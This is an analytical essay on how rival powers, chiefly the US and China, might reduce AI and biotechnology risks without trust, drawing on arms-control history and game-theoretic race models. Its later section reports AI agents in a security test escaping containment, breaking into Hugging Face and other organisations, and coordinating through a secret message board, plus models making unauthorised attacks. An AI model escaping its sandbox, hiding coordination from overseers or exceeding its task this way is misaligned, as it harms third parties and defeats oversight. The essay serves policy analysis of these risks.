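# Mutual risk reduction between rival powers: agreements on AI and biotechnology without trust

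## The problem and its basic terms

Rival states sometimes agree to limit a dangerous technology while still preparing for war with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did so with nuclear missiles. The United States and China are now discussing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Biotechnology presents a similar problem, and Russia matters there as well. In each case, the rivals fear what the technology could do, but they also want to lead in it and don't believe each other's promises.

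American policy towards China in late 2026 combined these attitudes. In September the two governments agreed to keep talking about AI safety despite their rivalry and accusations of AI theft (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). On November 10 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the two countries would keep competing over AI but had to work together to reduce its risks (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later he said that the lead of American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

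### What arms control means

Mutual risk reduction means measures that rivals accept because each expects to be safer itself. Much of the thinking behind it comes from nuclear arms control, especially *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher's history of these ideas, summarises Schelling and Halperin's proposal that nuclear adversaries could pursue these aims through both binding agreements and looser cooperative measures.

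This definition requires neither a treaty nor fewer weapons. Schelling and Halperin also had in mind tacit restraint, where each side holds back for as long as the other does. They thought the danger of nuclear war depended more on the technical character of each side's forces than on the size of the stockpiles. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early, so self-interest alone gives each side a reason to want the other's missiles to be safe.

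The term "arms control" fits AI and biotechnology less well, because companies and universities do much of the work, mostly for civilian ends. Gallagher's definition is broad enough to cover any cooperative constraint on "security-related capabilities or behavior" among sovereign states. But "mutual risk reduction" is the more natural term for measures such as common laboratory safety standards, which military officers would be unlikely to recognise as arms control.

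Such agreements can have three different aims, which people who argue about them often confuse. The first is to abolish a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, does this, as did the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, though only for land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and only for two countries. The second is to limit a weapon that both sides will keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the number of battleships and restricted fortified bases in the Pacific. The third, more modest aim is to reduce the chance of accident or misuse. States can pursue it without limiting their weapons, by agreeing on confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or data exchanges, that reduce misunderstanding.

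These aims require very different amounts of verification. A small hidden stock of weapons can matter a great deal under a total ban, because the other side has none, but it changes little under a generous limit. A hotline involves almost nothing to count. An argument against one aim may therefore not apply to the others. Even if no treaty could abolish advanced AI, for example, an alert system for AI accidents could still be useful.

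States' motives are also hard to infer from these aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of why states negotiate over weapons, lists advantage as a purpose alongside disarmament and stability. States may write rules that bind the rival more tightly than themselves, or choose equal limits on the kind of weapon the rival is better at making. In the naval agreements between the world wars, the United States and Britain imposed on Japan a ten-to-six ratio of naval strength in their own favour. Germany and Japan sought advantage by cheating. The existence of talks is therefore weak evidence that two governments have become more cooperative. But mixed motives need not make an agreement fail. The study's main case, the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, served all three purposes.

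### How developers make a frontier AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As models improve, a rule written for today's frontier may cover ordinary systems in a few years.

A model of this kind is a file containing a very large number of numerical parameters, also known as weights. To make one, a developer needs compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Training sets the parameters. In the basic version, a program gives the model a passage of text, compares the model's guess at the next word fragment with the actual one, and shifts the parameters very slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. In further rounds of training, the developer rewards good answers and successful work on tasks, and teaches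 the model to refuse dangerous requests. Those refusals are one example of a guardrail, which is any rule or safeguard that limits how people build, release or use a dangerous technology.

Nobody can tell what a model can do by reading the finished file. Developers find out by testing, and sometimes discover abilities they had not planned.

Developers release AI models in two main ways. Many keep the weights, which are the model's numerical parameters, on their own servers and let customers send in requests. The developer can then watch for abuse, block a user, repair a fault or withdraw the model. Others release open weights, meaning that they publish the parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

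Publishing a model's weights is, for practical purposes, irreversible. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Once other people have copies, the developer can remove the file from its own website but cannot delete theirs. Each copy works without the developer's help, and its owner can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests for far less than the original training cost. Theft has the same effect, except that the developer may not know it has happened. A rival's inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed a missile by watching it do so, but if they watch it delete a copy of a model's weights, they cannot tell whether other copies remain.

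For this reason, proposals to control AI tend to focus on what happens before release, and particularly on compute, because chips are physical objects that can't be copied like a file. But controlling chips is still not simple, because users can rent them from another continent. AsiaOne reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

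### Which parts of biotechnology matter

The parts of biotechnology that matter here are those relevant to making or changing an organism that causes disease. Most of the field, including insulin production and crop breeding, raises no special problem between rival powers.

Pathogen research is the oldest of them. Scientists grow dangerous microbes, study how they infect and spread, and sometimes alter them to learn which changes make them more harmful. The microbes can leak from the laboratory, and a weapons programme could use the knowledge and trained people the research produces.

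DNA synthesis is the manufacture of genetic material from a written sequence. A customer sends a company a file containing the sequence and receives the DNA by post, without handling the organism that naturally carries it. Some viruses can be recreated by putting their genetic material into living cells. Researchers at Stony Brook University in New York State recreated poliovirus in 2002, starting from short pieces of synthetic DNA. Many synthesis companies now compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

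Some AI tools design biological sequences. Developers train them on proteins or genomes instead of the mostly ordinary text used for chatbots. A scientist specifies a property, such as binding to a certain target, and the tool proposes sequences that might have it. Somebody still has to build and test the proposed molecule, and many proposals fail. The tool's output is a sequence file, which a synthesis company takes as its input, so these tools link AI to biotechnology. Many of them need much less compute than a frontier model, so a compute limit designed for frontier AI could miss them entirely.

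### Dual use

AI and biotechnology are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. A company can use an AI model that finds software flaws to repair its own systems, and an intelligence service can use it to break into someone else's. An experiment may identify the mutations that allow a virus to escape human antibodies. Vaccine designers need this information to prepare for the next variant, but weapons designers could use it to defeat the vaccine.

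The problem is older than AI or biotechnology. Gallagher recounts that in 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Committee, which advised the US government on atomic energy, argued that only an international agency could manage a technology with both civil and military uses. But a much larger group of officials and experts wanted the United States to make the most of its nuclear superiority while it lasted.

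Because AI and biotechnology are dual use, states cannot ban them without giving up the medicine or industry that comes with them. Dual use also complicates inspection. The equipment looks much the same whatever its owner intends, so finding it does not prove a violation. Inspectors need to know what the work is for, which is harder to observe than a missile silo.

### Self-interest, altruism and trust

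A government may accept limits on its own conduct even if it believes its rival is hostile and dishonest. Mutual risk reduction therefore requires neither altruism, which would mean accepting a limit for the sake of people in the rival country, nor trust, which would mean expecting the rival to keep a promise even when it could gain by breaking it unnoticed.

Sometimes restraint benefits a state whatever its rival does. A government that improves safety in its own pathogen laboratories protects its own cities first, so it has good reason to continue even if the rival does not do the same. In harder cases, restraint benefits a state only while its rival is restrained too. The state then wants assurance that the rival will comply, and if it cannot rely on trust, that assurance must come from its own ability to detect cheating and respond.

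American officials were reasoning this way by the early 1950s, when relations with Moscow were very poor. Gallagher describes a State Department advisory committee under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, which thought that reliable international control of nuclear weapons was impossible once the Soviet Union had them, but that unrestricted competition would be suicidal. The committee recommended limiting the number and type of weapons so that neither side need fear a "sudden knock-out blow". Its plan, which did not rely on Soviet goodwill, called for enough checking to detect major violations but no more openness than the Soviet Union could tolerate.

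Self-interest can also justify simply talking. In July 2026 former US officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can learn about the United States from the same talks, so whether the talks are worthwhile depends on what each side reveals.

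### Three questions about any agreement

Whether two distrustful states can sustain a limit comes down to three questions:

1. Does restraint pay?
2. Can each side see the other cheat?
3. Can it answer the cheating in time?

Gallagher's main argument is that whether restraint benefits a country is largely a political question, because the answer depends on beliefs about the rival that evidence rarely settles. Schelling and Halperin assumed that both superpowers, each able to destroy the other, shared an overriding interest in avoiding all-out nuclear war. Officials in the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, faced the same rival and the same weapons but believed that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win such a war, and concluded that American superiority was safer than a stable balance. Such differences in belief make it hard for an analysis of AI risk, however good,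 to bring two governments to agree, though governments can also accept the same measure for different reasons.

Detecting cheating requires both monitoring, which is gathering information about what a rival is doing, and verification, which is using that information to judge whether the rival is keeping the agreement. Neither has to be perfect. In the first years of the nuclear age, the United States wanted proof that intrusive inspections worked before it would accept any controls, and the negotiations made no progress. Schelling, Halperin and their colleagues proposed a lower standard. They considered checking "adequate" if it discouraged cheating on a scale that mattered militarily, or revealed it in time for the other side to protect itself.

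The words "in time" connect detection with response. No court or police force stands above the great powers, so the injured side has to respond itself. It might resume the activity it had given up, or penalize the cheater in some other way. Schelling and Halperin expected that the response would usually be less dramatic, with more negotiation over what the rule meant, whether anybody had broken it, and what would follow if the breach continued. Negotiation works if the cheater gains slowly, but if a few months of secret work could produce a decisive capability, even a perfectly accurate report is of little use if it arrives afterwards.

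An agreement that is weak in one respect can still work if it is strong in another. States can accept poor monitoring when cheating would bring only a small gain, and they hardly need monitoring when restraint benefits each state whatever its rival does. The hardest case is a ban on something that would give a decisive advantage and is easy to hide, and some of the most ambitious proposals for AI and biology come close to this.

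As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents, although Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent says Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither government has announced any limit on how capable its country's AI models may become. In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

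## When restraint serves a state's own interest

A government deciding whether to hold back on a dangerous technology must guess what its rival will do. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, researchers classify such situations by each side's best reply to the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used two standard games to explain how states that all prefer peace can still end up arming against each other. In a third game, a state does best to restrain itself whatever its rival does.

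### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent, so both talk and both end up worse off than if neither had. Two states choosing whether to race for a weapon are in this position if each ranks the outcomes, from best to worst: race alone, both restrain, both race, restrain alone. A promise doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word. Restraint is possible only if something beyond this single choice supports it, such as repeated dealings between states that can detect each other's moves.

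In Rousseau's stag hunt, if all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Here a state's first two preferences switch places, so it would rather restrain along with its rival than race alone. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither state gains by leaving it, but mutual racing is also stable because neither wants to restrain alone.

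Fear alone can ruin a stag hunt. Jervis noted that a hunter may worry that another doesn't understand the situation, can't resist chasing a rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the group, and that voicing the suspicion makes it more likely to come true. In a starker example from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

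In the third game, restraint is a state's better choice whether its rival shows restraint or races. An example is a government making its own pathogen laboratories safer.

Governments do not always consider every possibility before deciding which game they are in. Jervis quoted a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, and favoured a British railway. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

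In the security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis argues that its strongest driver is the harm a state would suffer if it showed restraint and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. The central disagreement in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb was how much harm the United States would suffer if the Soviet Union built it first. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin that a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

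### A worked example

The game between two states can change as the danger grows. The following payoffs are invented. If both states restrain themselves, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and its rival gets −3. If both race, each gets 1. Each racer also has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that reduces each state's payoff by 30, and the two risks are independent.

A state that races while its rival holds back then gets 5 − 30*p* on average. The rival gets −3 − 30*p*, because it suffers from the racing state's disaster too. If both race, the chance of a disaster is 2*p* − *p*², so each gets 1 − 30(2*p* − *p*²).

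| *p* | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 | 4.4 | −3.6 | −0.2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 0.10 | 3 | 2 | −6 | −4.7 | Do what the rival does |
| 0.20 | 3 | −1 | −9 | −9.8 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race even though both would be better off if they both showed restraint. The second row is a stag hunt. In the third, restraint is each state's best choice whatever the other does.

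The first switch comes when racing against a restrained rival is no longer worthwhile. Racing gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) but adds an expected loss of 30*p*, which exceeds the gain once *p* is above about 0.067. The second comes when racing against a rival that is also racing is no longer worthwhile. Joining the race gains 4 points (1 instead of −3) but raises the chance of disaster by *p* − *p*², and the expected loss from that added risk passes 4 points at a *p* of about 0.16.

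A shared danger can replace trust in the sense that the two governments need not like each other any better in the last row than in the first. In the middle range, however, it replaces trust only partly, because a state should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. The probability it needs is at least 82 percent at *p* = 0.08, 57 percent at 0.10, and 15 percent at 0.14.

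Jervis's point about vulnerability also applies here, because a state that makes itself harder to exploit needs less confidence in its rival before restraining itself. Suppose that a state restraining alone loses 10 before any disaster, instead of 3. The first switch doesn't move, so mutual restraint is still stable at *p* = 0.10, but each side must now be 89 percent confident that the other will restrain itself, up from 57 percent. If a state restraining alone loses only 1, restraint at *p* = 0.10 is its best choice whatever its rival does.

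### Both sides have to believe in the danger

Each government acts on its own estimate of *p*, and these estimates may differ. If one government puts *p* at 0.10 and the other puts it at 0.02, the second will race whatever the first does. The first, expecting this, will race too, since by its own estimate racing yields −4.7 and holding back alone yields −6. Even two governments that both put *p* at 0.10 can end up racing if each doubts that the other shares its estimate.

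A rival's warnings are poor evidence of danger. A government that privately thinks the danger is small would gain by persuading its rival that it is large, because it could then keep developing the technology while its rival held back. So a scientific finding that both governments can check for themselves is better evidence than a speech about shared risk.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argued that the Cuban Missile Crisis convinced Cold War leaders that the danger of nuclear war was real, and that nothing comparable has since persuaded leaders in Washington, Beijing and Moscow that having no agreement could be catastrophic. He doubted that Cold War false alarms, such as the one over a NATO exercise in 1983, had much effect on governments' willingness to negotiate.

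### When the disaster harms one side more

Now suppose the first state loses 30 in a disaster, as before, but the second loses only 10. At *p* = 0.10 the second state gets 4 by racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it races. The first state can't improve matters by holding back, so it races too, even though it would lose three times as much in a disaster.

At *p* = 0.18 the result is worse for the more vulnerable state. It now prefers restraint even if its rival races (−8.4 versus −8.8), while the rival still slightly prefers racing alone (3.2 versus 3). So the vulnerable state restrains itself, the rival races, and the vulnerable state bears most of the risk. It can't credibly threaten to race in reply, because doing so would leave it worse off than restraint.

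*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic study of a pause in AI development, has a similar result for a leading state whose rival leaves the pause to gain a decisive capability. In its scenario, cooperating through a 36-month pause carries a risk of 2.3 percent, compared with 80 percent for racing from the start. After such a breakout, the leader would be safer staying in the pause than racing, so its threat to race would not deter the rival, however good the monitoring. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. Greater danger gives a state more reason to restrain itself, but it can also make the state less able to deter a rival that feels safer.

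The more vulnerable state could offer a concession on another issue in return for its rival's restraint. At *p* = 0.18, the rival gives up only 0.2 by restraining itself, while the more vulnerable state gains more than 11, so a modest concession would leave both better off. Bargaining over that concession would be difficult. Weisiger drew on Schelling's distinction between the gains two sides share from a deal and each side's wish to get the better part of it. A government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to ask for more.

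If states care only about relative advantage, meaning what they gain or lose compared with the rival, a disaster that hurts both equally does not affect their decisions. A state that races alone gains a lead of 8 points, and its lead is still 8 after a disaster that takes 30 from each side. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work, as a prisoner's dilemma on this basis. It scores each economy's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, with no term for a disaster that hurts both. That scoring makes the conclusion inevitable, but the conclusion is much less persuasive when the danger could destroy the state itself.

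### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first well-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with a probability equal to the safety it gave up.

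A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team, so at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When capability and safety count equally and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the model's formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster for two teams at full enmity and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero.

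More surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when two fully hostile teams each know their own capability, or everybody's. A weak team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. The data exchanges that arms controllers favour could therefore increase the risk if they revealed how far ahead or behind each state was. An inspector could avoid revealing this by reporting only whether a state was keeping to a limit, although keeping the two kinds of information apart may be hard in practice.

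The model is more useful for understanding what makes a race more dangerous than for judging whether states must race at all. It assumes that no team can propose that everybody stop, and that disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. A government that thought AI could kill its whole population would presumably consider that worse than losing.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

Some Americans want a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The proposal assumes that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational, understand this, and put survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant both assumptions and argue that they count against the proposal.

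If so, they argued, a race is dangerous at each stage. A rival that sees such a weapon coming has reason to steal the work or attack the data centres before the weapon is ready. Progress fast enough to give one state a decisive lead would also leave little time to learn how to control the system. If the builders lose control of it, they face something stronger than any army. If they keep control, the few people who command the system could overpower their own country's institutions as easily as a foreign state. Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two powers are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that even quite imperfect verification could keep them out of a race.

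The argument from loss of control is strong, because a system too weak to threaten its makers would also be too weak to justify the race. The conclusion about verification is less well supported. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. With those figures, restraint is a state's better choice as long as the chance that its rival will also restrain itself is above about 11 percent.

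But they also gave an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and it regards both outcomes as equally fatal. It would then hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build one. How good verification must be depends heavily on which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

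The assumption of decisive advantage is also open to doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon erase any lead. If they are right, states have less reason to race or to fear a rival's race. Governments could still compete over AI for ordinary economic and military gains, and the argument for mutual restraint would not apply to that competition. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

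It is also unclear whether both governments see the situation as the argument requires. Rendall and his co-authors judged that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is correct, an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to win. Katzke and Futerman presented the concentration of power mainly as a threat to American democracy, but leaders who expected to hold that power might not see it as a drawback.

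Later work has mostly supported the stag hunt, but the result depends closely on the numbers chosen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reached it by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that deterrence and cooperation would limit the risks of not racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, presents a model in which mutual restraint becomes stable at a 10 percent risk of disaster if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that the risk would have to be well over 50 percent, because a state that held back could do nothing once its rival had secretly built an AI that worked. The essay is right that the badness of losing does not change the threshold. But, as in the worked example,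 a worse loss does raise the confidence each side needs before it restrains itself, which was Ash's concern.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, produced all three games in a single model, assuming that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Under their formulas, mutual restraint between two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, restraint becomes each state's best choice whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also found a fourth case, in which the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up. A state that pauses in this model can still win, so pausing is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

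### Whether one side's restraint reduces the danger

In the worked example, restraint is sometimes best even against a racer, because each racer adds a separate risk. Other models leave out this added risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries choosing between a normal and an accelerated programme. If either accelerates, both suffer the same loss. Suppose that accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent, and that first place is worth 10 more than second. The expected gain is 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the loss is less than 2 and a stag hunt if it is more.

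The third game never appears, however great the harm from acceleration. Once the rival has accelerated, that harm is already present, and a country that stays cautious only lowers its own chance of winning. The LessWrong essayist made the same point in the discussion below the essay. For restraint to be the best choice whatever the rival does, over a wide range of risks, the loser's AI must also be able to cause the disaster.

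Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a bigger shared catastrophe does not slow a race once it has begun. Both the leader and the follower suffer the catastrophe, so it cancels out when each compares deploying first with waiting. Only the prize still affects the choice, and waiting is worth almost nothing because the follower gets almost none of it. Tan calls the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Small disasters would not serve as a warning either, since the prize would still be there. Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm or by sharing the prize.

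In the worked example, racing similarly becomes the better reply again when *p* passes about 0.84, because a racing rival is then so likely to cause a disaster on its own that a state gains little safety by staying out. Tan presents the RAND model as describing the choice before a race begins, and his own as describing a race in which the rival's acceleration is a given. That is a reason to seek agreement early, but agreement may still be possible later, because two states that can still stop together would avoid a risk that neither could avoid alone.

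*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety research, so the leader can reduce it by pausing. Of the model's two main strategies, racing and keeping pace with safety research, only racing is stable at low risk. Both can be stable at intermediate risk, but permanent mutual racing cannot be stable at high risk.

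The intermediate range is wider the more one firm's progress hurts the other, and faster safety research lowers the level of risk at which restraint becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government has more to lose than profits if its rival gets ahead.

The right model depends on the technology. Each laboratory that works with dangerous viruses could have a leak, so a country that closes one of its own removes a risk whatever its rival does. But if the danger comes from whichever state first deploys a superintelligence, a country that stops developing one may leave its rival to create the same risk.

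## Which dangers of AI and biotechnology fall on both sides

The game models put all the harm from racing into one number and mostly assume that both states suffer equally. Real dangers differ in how evenly they affect the two sides. A contagious virus crosses borders no matter who releases it, while an army can aim a cyberweapon at a chosen target.

### Misuse by people outside government

A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's authority, such as a terrorist or criminal organisation. Attacks by non-state actors are the easiest danger to describe as shared, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants such people to be able to shut down hospitals or start an epidemic. How much AI adds to this danger depends on the kind of attack, and the evidence that it adds to the danger is much stronger for hacking than for biology.

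Testers measure hacking ability on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI model tries to break into. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to imitate a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak point in its earlier ranges but not in this one. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

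Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated defences, but no security staff were watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended, though no passwords, and that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems. So the test doesn't show that a criminal with an ordinary subscription could do the same to a bank. But Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models had done original security research of a kind it had not seen before and could probably do more than the test showed.

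Real attackers are already using weaker tools. In September 2026, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise". It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these tools, Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. For now, AI mostly helps attackers work faster and at greater volume. The NCSC found that they were exploiting no new kinds of weakness,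 that their tools were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks.

The best evidence for biology is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with the filters that block dangerous biological questions switched off. Neither group received training except in safety and how to use AI. The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks.

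Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and the AI group got further through the steps of most tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial could rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

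For tasks done on a computer, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biosecurity-related problems. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

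The gap seems to exist only partly because laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can pick up from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, for example about which materials to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial's reassuring result may therefore already be out of date, although better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory work. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which discusses the same trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects. Trials with novices also provide little evidence about trained biologists, who may be the more dangerous users.

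Open-weight models spread both kinds of misuse across borders. An American company's refusals achieve very little if a criminal can download a Chinese model of similar ability and remove its safeguards. Protection then depends on the least careful developer with a capable model. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that open models trailed the frontier in hacking by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. If a lag of that size holds, anyone will be able to download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027, though the institute warned that its July figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match the frontier's latest jumps.

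This gives both governments a reason to want common rules on publishing model weights. But Beijing would give up more under such rules, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models and have used them to win customers abroad.

### Accidents and loss of control

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models and data for other developers. An AI agent is a model that can take actions by itself, such as running programs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the agents exploited security flaws, escaped the test environment and entered other organisations' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. At OpenAI's request, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied a week of the events and focused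 on how the agents had worked together through a secret message board, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's own failures were at least as important as the agents' skill. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that the company missed or failed to act on several other signs. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without naming a culprit, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

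The agents in this incident were working on a hacking task that OpenAI had set them, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have caught what they did. But neither the test's containment nor the people monitoring it stopped them. Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The Chinese company Moonshot had a similar incident, as did the AI Security Institute, which had allowed internet access in its own testing. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, the institute said the models it tested misbehaved "to an extent and severity that we did not anticipate". In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models on software that other people depend on.

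Small accidents of this kind mainly harm the developer and its neighbours, so each country has reason to prevent its own. A severe loss of control, in which people could no longer correct or switch off a very capable system, would threaten everybody. Nobody has observed one, and the argument that it could happen extrapolates from incidents like these to much stronger systems. Two governments can disagree about how far to extrapolate, but they don't have to agree about superintelligence to see that a system being tested in a Chinese laboratory could get into an American hospital's network, or the reverse.

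### Malfunctions that look like attacks

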